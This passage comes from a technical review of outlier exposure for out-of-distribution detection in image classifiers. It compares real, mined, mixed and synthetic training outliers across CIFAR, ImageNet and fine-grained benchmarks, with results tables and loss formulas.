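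Normal images should have energies below the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers should have energies above the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. If the margins are −8 and −4, for example, a normal image with an energy of −10 adds nothing to the loss. An outlier with an energy of −5 adds 1, and it stops adding to the loss once its energy reaches −4.

Both losses act on the network's outputs. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this leaves much of the information in the features unused. Their method fits one low-dimensional subspace to the features of normal images and another to those of the training outliers, while training the network to keep the two apart. An input is suspect if the outlier subspace reconstructs its features better than the normal one does. The outlier subspace describes only the outliers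 used in training, so this method also depends on how well those outliers represent future ones.

### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

A builder can add the outlier term to a finished classifier for a few more passes over the data, or include it from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned, for ten passes on CIFAR, after an initial 100 without outliers. They also compared the two approaches on a CIFAR-10 network, with FPR95 counting false alarms:

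| Training | Classification error (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 5.16 | 34.94 |
| Fine-tuned with OE | 5.27 | 9.50 |
| OE from scratch | 4.26 | 6.15 |

Training from scratch was better on both measures, but it takes more time and sometimes more memory. Fine-tuning achieved most of the reduction in false alarms and suits builders who already have a trained classifier.

### The 2018 experiments

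Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers for the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. For the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, they used the 22,000-class edition of ImageNet without the usual 1,000 classes. They tested each classifier on eight or nine other outlier sets, including noise, artificial blobs, textures, scenes and house numbers, and didn't adjust the method for any of them.

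| Normal data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with OE | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

Some of the gains were on outliers quite unlike those used in training. Training a house-number classifier against ordinary photographs raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

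OE improved detection only slightly in two cases, which the averages don't show. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 outliers from 75.4% to 75.7%. For the Places365 classifier, it raised the AUROC on scenes from 69 unfamiliar categories from 61.5% to 63.1%. In both cases, the test outliers closely resembled the normal data. However, OE helped more in another case with similar outliers, raising the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 87.9% to 93.3%.

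OE also helped models that don't classify. PixelCNN++ assigns a probability density to each image, and outliers should receive a low one. After training on CIFAR-10, it gave images of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's photographs, and its AUROC was 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that requires outliers to have lower densities than normal images, which raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

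### GAN samples and added noise

The 2018 paper also introduced the claim that real outliers work better than synthetic ones. Its main comparison was with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In the version that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, the GAN trains alongside the classifier and produces images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on them. They then fine-tuned this GAN-trained classifier with OE.

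| Normal data | AUROC, MSP | With GAN | With GAN, then OE | FPR95, MSP | With GAN | With GAN, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The GAN raised the AUROC by about two points on each dataset, but on CIFAR-10 it also increased false alarms. OE then added 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100.

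This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of real data, because the final network had trained on both real and synthetic outliers. In the main experiment, OE alone reached 97.8% on CIFAR-10 with a narrower version of the same network, so the GAN samples probably contributed little to the 97.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN's default settings throughout, which put it at a disadvantage compared with its original publication, where it was tuned separately for each test set. Default settings give a fairer comparison for a builder who doesn't know which outliers the detector will meet. The result applies to one early GAN, and later synthetic methods are considerably stronger.

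Synthetic noise worked even less well. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images and used the results as training outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. They give no figures for this finding.

Suppose the training outliers are normal images with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to every pixel. The noise increases the variance of the difference between two neighbouring pixels by $2\sigma^2$. Averaged over an image with about a thousand pixels, this increase is easy to detect with a simple filter in the network's first layer. The network can then predict a uniform distribution when the measured variance is high and classify as before when it is low. This brings the outlier loss close to its minimum, so the gradient almost vanishes and nothing else in the network has to change. A clean photograph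 of a bicycle has no added noise, so the network still classifies it as it did before.

Noise was still adequate for setting ReAct's clipping level on one ImageNet network, because the network's features were already fixed. Training with noise as the outlier data, however, lets the network learn a new feature that responds only to noise.

Real outliers can also offer shortcuts. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues had to process the outliers to look more like the normal data so that the network couldn't rely on superficial cues. This was less of a risk in the CIFAR experiments because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. The normal images and the training outliers therefore came from the same collection and had the same size, which left fewer differences in image processing for the network to exploit and made it more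 likely to learn about content.

### How much variety is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises what fraction of flagged inputs are outliers as the detector catches more outliers. With one outlier for every five normal images, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%.

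With outliers drawn from CIFAR-100, AUPR was 78.5% for ten classes, 85.1% for thirty and 85.3% for fifty, so adding classes beyond thirty barely changed the result. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 59.2% without OE and 90.5% when exposed to 80 Million Tiny Images. Ten classes therefore provided a large share of the benefit, and the much broader dataset added about five points to the best CIFAR-100 result.

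Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so the larger sets may have helped partly because they contained more images. A second test separates size from variety better. Using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier, while 50,000 images from the far more varied Tiny Images collection worked almost as well as the larger sample in the main experiment. CIFAR-10's ten classes may also be too few to cover what surrounds a normal dataset with a hundred classes.

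### Exposure to a few images, or one

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that far fewer outliers can be enough when the normal data are narrow. They studied anomaly detection, in which a single class, such as airplanes, is normal and every other class is anomalous at test time. They used each of thirty ImageNet classes in turn as the normal class and drew the training outliers from the larger version of ImageNet, excluding the usual 1,000 classes.

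An ordinary two-class classifier, trained to separate the normal class from all these outliers, had an average AUROC of 97.7%. The best earlier method, which used no outliers, scored 91.6%. About 256 random outliers were enough for the classifier to beat that figure.

With fewer than about 32 outliers, a different model did better on ImageNet. Liznerski and colleagues call it hypersphere classification. It maps each image to a vector $\phi(x)$ and uses the squared length of the vector as the outlier score. Its loss is

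$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \|\phi(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is normal} \\ -\log\big(1 - e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

The first case pulls normal images towards the origin, and the second pushes outliers away from it. Because the normal images occupy a compact region, the model can flag an unfamiliar image even if it resembles none of the training outliers.

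For each of ten ImageNet classes, an evolutionary search selected the single training outlier with the highest test AUROC. Hypersphere classification averaged 79.3% with these images, about the same as with 32 random outliers. Because the search chose images by their test results, 79.3% is an upper limit. With the worst single outlier for each class, the two-class classifier averaged 26.3%, far below chance.

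These results are consistent with the 2018 findings on variety. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, making one class anomalous and all the others normal, the detectors needed more outliers to do well. This setup is closer to that of a CIFAR classifier, whose normal data span ten or a hundred classes. Variety helped in their main task too, although outliers from one class already worked fairly well.

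The relevance of the outliers mattered more than their quantity on MVTec-AD, a set of product photographs in which the anomalies are manufacturing defects such as damaged screws. Training on pictures of animals and vehicles evidently does little to help a network detect such defects. Even with all of ImageNet's extra classes as outliers, hypersphere classification scored about 70% and the two-class classifier 66%, while the best method of the time scored about 99%.

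Training on outliers can add little when the detector is already a large pre-trained model. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can compare a picture with the phrases "a photo of an airplane" and "a photo of something". Without any task-specific training, it scored 98.5% on the CIFAR-10 version of the task and 99.9% on the ImageNet one. OE raised the CIFAR-10 score to 99.6% and left the ImageNet score almost unchanged. Liznerski and colleagues caution that pre-training data may already contain the kinds of objects used as test anomalies.

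### What replaced 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers can no longer repeat the 2018 CIFAR experiments with the original outliers. MIT removed the outlier dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, in mid-2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory category names (The Next Web, 2020). Its creators had collected the images automatically by searching for nouns, and the collection was too large to check by hand. They asked users to delete their copies and said the dataset would not return, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

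No single dataset has taken its place. Some researchers use a set of 300,000 random images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared this set with YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million photographs, and found that OE worked better with the smaller set. As outliers, OpenOOD uses its 597 ImageNet classes for CIFAR classifiers and the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K for ImageNet-200.

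### OE on current benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested OE with these replacement outliers on OpenOOD. *RankOOD* (2026) reprints their results alongside those of newer detectors, with separate figures for each test set. The table compares the AUROC (%) of OE with that of four detectors that use no outliers in training. LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits constant during training. RankOOD trains the network to put all the classes in a consistent order and flags inputs that break that order.

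| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| RankOOD | 90.2 | 93.2 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 92.1 |
| OE | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

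OE leads on near outliers for both CIFAR datasets, by more than seven points on CIFAR-100. On far outliers, at least one detector trained without outlier data beats it in every column, and on ImageNet-200 it does worse than plain MSP. OE also lowers classification accuracy by about half a percentage point.

OE's large lead on CIFAR-100 comes from one test set. OE detects Tiny ImageNet with an AUROC of 99.9%, but CIFAR-10 with only 76.7%, slightly worse than MSP's 78.5%. Tiny ImageNet and OE's training outliers share no classes, but both come from ImageNet. The network may have learned to recognise ImageNet pictures in general, much as the 2018 network recognised noise. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the result to the similarity between the two sets, and conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones.

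The CIFAR-100 ranking changes if Tiny ImageNet is left out and the other five test sets are averaged. OE then scores 80.5%, above MSP (77.9%) but below the nearest-neighbour score (81.3%) and RankOOD (82.7%). On CIFAR-10, OE keeps most of its advantage over MSP, with 94.9% against 90.0%, although LogitNorm reaches 95.6% without outliers.

OpenOOD has no OE result for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to assemble training outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets, and knew of no method of this kind that had succeeded at that scale.

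## Whether outliers close to the normal data help more

Most images in a large outlier collection look nothing like the normal data, and once a network has learned to be uncertain about them, further training on them barely changes it. Hard outliers keep producing a gradient, so the network should learn more from each one.

### How near outliers constrain a boundary

Suppose each input is a single number, normal inputs lie between 0 and 10, and the detector flags everything above a boundary $b$. If the only training outlier is at 50, any boundary between 10 and 50 separates it from the normal inputs. If the learner puts $b$ halfway, at 30, the detector will miss a later outlier at 20. Adding a training outlier at 12 narrows the range to 10 to 12, and the halfway boundary, now 11, catches the later outlier. Adding a thousand training outliers beyond 50 instead would have left the boundary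 at 30.

Random sampling usually takes many draws to find an outlier close to the normal data. Suppose the normal data extends up to 10 and outliers are spread evenly between 10 and 110. Only the outlier nearest the normal data affects the boundary, and with $n$ random outliers, it lies on average $100/(n+1)$ above the normal data. That distance is 10 for nine outliers and 1 for 99.

If outliers can also fall below 0, the detector needs a lower boundary too. The training outlier at 12 doesn't help set it, and neither would another near outlier at 13, so the detector may accept an input at −40. An outlier at −50 would help, although it is far from the normal data, because a lower boundary halfway between −50 and 0 catches the input at −40. An image has thousands of pixel values, so outliers can differ from the normal data in a vast number of directions, and a set of near outliers can leave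 most of those directions without a boundary.

The theory behind ATOM, the mining method of Chen and colleagues, requires outliers in every direction around the normal data. It models the normal data as a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions and the detector as a ball around it. The useful outliers lie on a sphere outside the cloud, and their density in every direction is at least $\eta$ times what it would be if they were spread evenly. Selecting these outliers reduces the number of normal images needed for a good detector, in one case from the order of $d^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, that is from about 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of outliers that the theorem requires grows as $1/\eta^2$, so it gives no guarantee if there are no outliers in some direction.

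### A comparison on CIFAR-100

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared training outliers at different distances from the normal data. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outlier exposure (OE), using SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs or generated near outliers as the outliers. They used Tiny ImageNet, which no model had trained on, as a test set.

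The generated images came from a GAN with two extra terms in its loss. One keeps the images visually close to the training images, as measured by the features of a pre-trained network. The other rewards images on which $T$ classifiers disagree:

$$I(x) = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H[p_t(x)]$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the prediction of classifier $t$ and $H$ is entropy, which is high for spread-out predictions. If one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so $I(x)$ is 0.69. Mukhoti and colleagues kept images with $I(x)$ between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude both normal-looking images and very strange ones.

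The table gives AUROC in per cent for two networks. Dashes mark cases where the training and test outliers would have come from the same dataset.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50: SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Wide-ResNet: SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| SVHN | – | 80.0 | 80.0 | – | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 | – | 83.1 | 84.5 | – | 83.0 |
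| Generated | 87.0 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 85.6 |

The generated outliers did best in every column. This supports the view that outliers close to the normal data help more, but it gives no reason to prefer real outliers, because these were synthetic. They did not show recognisable objects, and Mukhoti and colleagues describe the ImageNet version as patches of the original classes in an odd order.

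The two real datasets provide weaker evidence. CIFAR-10 beat SVHN by 3.1 points on Tiny ImageNet with the ResNet-50, but by only 0.2 with the Wide-ResNet. CIFAR-10 also resembles Tiny ImageNet more than SVHN does, so closeness to the test outliers, rather than to the normal data, could explain its advantage.

With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the Wide-ResNet gained 1.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, which roughly agrees with the small benefit Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018. The ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points, but its baseline AUROC of 79.52% is the same as the accuracy listed beside it, which may be a copying error. Mukhoti and colleagues didn't include a large, varied outlier set, so their experiment can't show whether closeness matters more than variety.

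### Mining a large pool

Mining means searching a collection that the builders already have for hard outliers. ATOM gives its classifier an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as the outlier score. Before each pass through the training data, it scores 400,000 random images from the collection and sorts them from most to least normal-looking. It then skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images, so $q = 0$ selects the hardest quarter and $q = 0.75$ the easiest. It also makes small adversarial changes to half of the outliers in each batch.

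The table shows the FPR95, here the percentage of outliers missed, averaged over six test sets. The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Outliers selected | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 2.7 | 51.5 |
| $q = 0$ (hardest) | 0.1 | 2.2 | 44.4 |
| $q = 0.125$ | 1.3 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| $q = 0.25$ | 1.4 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| $q = 0.5$ | 2.1 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| $q = 0.75$ (easiest) | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 |

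The hardest outliers were the best choice for SVHN and the worst of the five mined selections for CIFAR-100. The pool contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, which a good detector scores as normal, so mining with $q = 0$ picks them first. When Chen and colleagues tried a small-image version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ was best for all three datasets, and the miss rate for CIFAR-100 fell to 15.5%. But hardness doesn't fully explain the benefit of mining, because even the easiest quarter beat random selection on CIFAR-100.

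Mining helped more when an attacker altered the test outliers' pixels to get them accepted. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the miss rate for these altered images from 44.3% to 20.6%. Such attacks push outliers towards the boundary, so a loose boundary causes more misses than it does with unaltered images.

A rule that relies only on current scores can keep selecting outliers from the same part of the boundary. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, add randomness to avoid this. POEM fits a linear function $w^\top \phi(x)$ of the network's features $\phi(x)$, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for normal images. Its boundary score is

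$$G(x) = -|w^\top \phi(x)|$$

which is highest for images that the function places near zero. The fit gives a probability distribution over $w$, and POEM draws a new $w$ from it before each pass. The draws vary most where the data have not yet settled the boundary, so the selection spreads over the uncertain parts. From 400,000 pool images it keeps the 50,000 with the highest scores.

Suppose three pool images have values of 2.5, 0.2 and −2.8. POEM selects the image at 0.2 first. ATOM with $q = 0$ would probably start with the one at −2.8, even though it looks firmly normal and may be a near-duplicate.

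With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, POEM missed 15.1% of outliers, compared with 19.3% for random selection with the same loss and score. Tripling the number of random outliers only lowered the miss rate to 19.2%, so using more outliers did not make up for choosing them at random. ATOM's selection method, without adversarial training, missed 20.0%, but it also used a different loss. Training took 10.3 hours with POEM and 5.0 hours with random selection.

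Ming and colleagues also prove that, when the normal data and the outliers each form one Gaussian cluster, an upper limit on the detector's error falls as the training outliers move closer to the boundary between the clusters. Because the model has only one outlier cluster, the theorem doesn't cover new outliers on another side of the normal data.

The ATOM and POEM experiments used house numbers, textures and scenes as test outliers, which are all far from CIFAR. The results therefore show that training on outliers close to the normal data can help a detector catch distant outliers, but they don't show how much it helps when the test outliers are also close.

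Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) later found smaller gains in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, where they fine-tuned already trained classifiers. Their outlier pool for CIFAR was Tiny ImageNet, which has only 100,000 training images and so leaves less to select from. POEM's miss rate was 1.4 points lower than random selection's on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-10, but 0.9 points higher on ImageNet, where the pool was different.

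### Mixing normal images with outliers

Mining can't help if the pool contains nothing close to the normal data. This is a common problem for classifiers with fine distinctions between classes, such as bird species, where the likely outlier is another bird. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, create near outliers by combining a normal image $x_{\text{in}}$ with a training outlier $x_{\text{out}}$:

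$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,U$$

Here $y_{\text{in}}$ is the correct label, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. So a blend of 60% robin and 40% teapot has a target probability of just over 60% for "robin". The network learns to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the normal data. A second version of this method, MixOE, pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of blending them. MixOE reduces to ordinary OE when $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.

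The experiments used four image collections, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each one, some classes were held out as near test outliers, and the other three collections supplied the far ones. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues took the training outliers from a web collection after removing all pictures related to the four subjects. The table shows how the percentage of outliers caught changed relative to plain MSP when the threshold accepted 95% of normal images. The MixOE columns use the patch version.

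| Normal data | Near outliers: OE | Near outliers: MixOE | Far outliers: OE | Far outliers: MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +8.0 | +27.6 | +28.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +12.8 | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +7.4 | +4.9 | +5.4 |
| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +29.3 | +23.2 |

Plain outlier exposure (OE) improved the detection of far outliers but slightly weakened the detection of near ones. Training on the hardest images in the pool weakened near-outlier detection further, by 3.1 points for aircraft, 4.9 for cars and 2.3 for birds. MixOE improved the detection of both kinds and raised classification accuracy by about one point, but it still caught only about 27% of the unfamiliar birds.

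The benefit of using outliers close to the normal data seems to depend on the task. When Zhu and colleagues tested MixOE on CIFAR-100, it missed 35.3% of outliers, while OE missed 27.7%. They note that MixOE was designed for fine-grained classes, and their test outliers were mostly textures and scenes.

### Unlabelled deployment data and contamination

A deployed classifier receives the outliers that its detector has to catch, but they are unlabelled and mixed with mostly normal inputs. WOODS (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) trains on this mixture directly. It minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts as normal, while keeping false alarms and classification errors on labelled normal data below fixed limits. If the mixture contains 900 normal images and 100 outliers and the false-alarm limit is 5%, the detector can flag only about 45 of the normal images, so it has to flag outliers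 to reduce the accepted share further.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured how such contamination affects training. They used half of the CIFAR training images as labelled data and mixed the other half, unlabelled, with random web images. The table shows the average FPR95 over six test sets. Without outlier data, this average was 33.4% for CIFAR-10 and 74.7% for CIFAR-100.

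| Normal images among the outliers | CIFAR-10: OE | WOODS | TaylorOE | CIFAR-100: OE | WOODS | TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 41.5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 42.1 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 52.5 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 57.8 | 48.0 | 42.8 |
| 90% | 16.8 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 78.0 | 59.9 | 50.9 |
| 95% | 28.1 | 17.8 | 11.4 | 82.3 | 65.9 | 61.3 |

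Ordinary OE performed almost as well when normal images made up 10% of the outlier mixture. At 90%, it did worse on CIFAR-100 than using no outlier data. WOODS and TaylorOE still improved detection at 95%. The outliers in the mixture did not come from the test sets, so this experiment does not test the main advantage of deployment data, which is that it contains the outliers the detector will encounter in use.

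Mining can turn mild contamination into a serious problem. If 1% of a 400,000-image pool is normal and a greedy rule selects the 50,000 most normal-looking images, the selection may include all 4,000 normal images, which would raise contamination from 1% to 8%.

TaylorOE reduces the influence of images that the network confidently accepts. It replaces each $-\log p$ in the OE loss with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series:

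$$-\log p \approx \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

(The paper prints $n!$ in the denominator, apparently by mistake, since that series does not add up to $-\log p$.) Keeping only the first $t$ terms multiplies the usual gradient for each class by $1-(1-p)^t$. With $t = 30$, a class with a probability of 5% keeps 79% of its usual gradient towards the uniform target, and one with a probability of one in a million keeps 0.003%. When the network makes a confident prediction, nearly every other class has a tiny probability, so the image has almost no effect on training. But the same happens to an outlier that the network confidently mistakes for a normal image. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect that this is why TaylorOE combined poorly with a method that makes outliers harder.

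Semantically coherent detection addresses the problem of normal images mixed into outlier data, in both training and testing. A Tiny ImageNet picture of a truck, for example, counts as normal for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Tiny ImageNet, including its trucks, as unlabelled training data. On this CIFAR-10 benchmark, outlier exposure (OE) missed 50.5% of outliers, compared with 46.0% for a classifier trained without outliers.

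Peng and colleagues' method sorts unlabelled images by energy into normal images, outliers and a group to discard. For CIFAR-10, an image counts as normal if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled images, and as an outlier if its energy is higher than that of 70% of them. The method missed 13.1% of outliers, compared with 20.5% when it had to classify every image as normal or an outlier. The miss rate depends heavily on the cut-offs, ranging from 13.1% to 87.4% across the 27 pairs they report, and the pair they used was the best of these.

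### Combining hard and varied outliers

Emphasizing hard outliers can also reduce what a detector learns from other useful examples. In the 2018 study, Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight in the OE loss, which improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise. They concluded that a detector doesn't necessarily learn every useful cue from examples close to the normal data. In the one-dimensional example, this is like adding outliers at 12 and 13 but none on the lower side.

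Zhu and colleagues divided training outliers into five groups by diversity and found that OE worked best with the most diverse group. Their own method, DivOE, keeps part of each batch unchanged and makes the rest harder by shifting their pixels in the direction that raises the OE loss. Compared with OE, it reduced the miss rate from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. It also improved both POEM and ATOM's mining rule on the two CIFAR datasets. They also varied the share of altered outliers and found that altering the whole batch could worsen detection, so the detector still benefited from the unaltered ones.

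## Synthetic outliers built to resemble the normal data

MixOE and DivOE make outliers harder to detect, but both start from a collection of real outliers. Other methods build near outliers from the normal data alone, or with a ready-made image generator.

### The case for doing without a real dataset

A real outlier dataset takes work to collect, and builders have to remove every image that shows a normal class. The remaining images may include nothing close to the normal data. A network trained on them can also learn to recognise where the images came from instead of what they show, as may have happened with Tiny ImageNet in the OpenOOD tests. Builders can place synthetic outliers near any class they choose and replace them as the network learns.

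The case for synthetic outliers that resemble the normal data is strongest when the normal images have misleading backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier can get most labels right from the background alone and may accept any picture of water as a waterbird. Training on car photographs as outliers does little to correct this, because few of them show water, whereas training on images with the bird destroyed and the water left intact addresses the error directly.

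*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, CVPR 2026) builds outliers of this kind with a method called ASCOOD. On test images with familiar backgrounds but unfamiliar content, ASCOOD reached an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 92.6% for outlier exposure (OE) with car photographs and 77.2% for plain MSP.

### Near outliers compared with noise

Random noise and near outliers are both synthetic, but they affect training differently. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of synthetic outliers under one setup for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it. The normal data were the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and the test outliers came from COCO, another collection of photographs.

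| Training outliers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7 |
| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Pixel blends of two normal objects | 61.2–64.0 |
| Normal features with Gaussian noise added | 68.0 |
| Pure Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0 |
| Low-likelihood features (VOS) | 88.7 |

Using pure noise as outliers gave a little under half of VOS's gain over the energy score. Training with noise added to normal features did much worse than training without outliers. Near outliers have to lie outside the normal data to be useful, but many of these noisy features probably still lay among the normal ones, so the loss required the network to treat the same region as both normal and abnormal.

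### Low-likelihood points in feature space

VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. It creates lists of feature values instead of images, and repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Store the features of 1,000 recent training examples from each class.
2. Compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, as in the Mahalanobis score.
3. Draw 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian distribution and keep the least likely one.
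4. Pass this point $v$ through the network's last layer to get its energy $E(v)$.
5. Train the network to separate the energies of such points from those of normal examples.

The loss for the last step is

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a small network that learns to give outliers high values and normal examples low ones. Unlike Liu and colleagues' energy loss, it has no margins to choose.

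With 512 features, the points that VOS keeps are only about 12% farther from the mean than an average sample. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a Gaussian sample from its mean then averages 512, and the largest of 10,000 such values is typically about 640. The corresponding distances are about 22.6 and 25.3.

VOS needs no extra images and adds little computation, because its outliers pass through only the last layer. The earlier layers therefore never process an unfamiliar image, so VOS may not correct them if they give dogs features similar to those of cats.

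The method's benefit on CIFAR is uncertain. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.1% for VOS and 91.9% for the energy score on a Wide-ResNet. In Regmi's tests, VOS was ahead by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 VOS scored 78.6% against 80.9% for the energy score, and classification accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0%.

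### Other ways to place the points

VOS depends on each class's features forming a Gaussian cloud. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that this is too simple and look instead for directions in which the normal features hardly vary. They set aside the main directions, which together account for 90% of the variance, and move away from the class mean $\mu$ along one of the rest:

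$$z = \mu + \alpha v$$

They choose the distance $\alpha$ so that the point's Mahalanobis score falls between $q_{95}$ and $q_{99}$, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores of held-out normal images. If the features have variance $\lambda$ along $v$, the score is $\alpha^2/\lambda$, so $\alpha$ must lie between $\sqrt{\lambda q_{95}}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda q_{99}}$. For example, if $q_{95} = 25$ and $q_{99} = 36$, $\alpha$ must be between 1.0 and 1.2 when the variance is 0.04, and between 10 and 12 when it is 4.

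Karzanov and Detyniecki report better results than earlier methods on near outliers, such as unseen classes from the same domain. Their use of percentiles comes from conformal prediction, but its guarantee does not hold because the held-out images influence the network that later scores them.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aim for more variety. Their method, HamOS, scales all features to unit length and starts at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes. It measures how abnormal a point $z$ is by $P(z)$, the average of its distances to the $k$-th nearest training example in each of the two classes. It then gives the point a random momentum $q$ and moves it according to the total energy

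$$H(z,q) = -\log P(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|q\|^2$$

The point moves like a ball on a surface that slopes down towards more abnormal regions, but its random momentum can carry it in many directions. Each stop becomes an outlier unless it falls too far inside a normal class, so one chain yields outliers at several distances from the normal data. HamOS lowered FPR95, averaged over five test sets, by 27.2% on CIFAR-10 and 6.0% on CIFAR-100 compared with other methods that used no real outliers.

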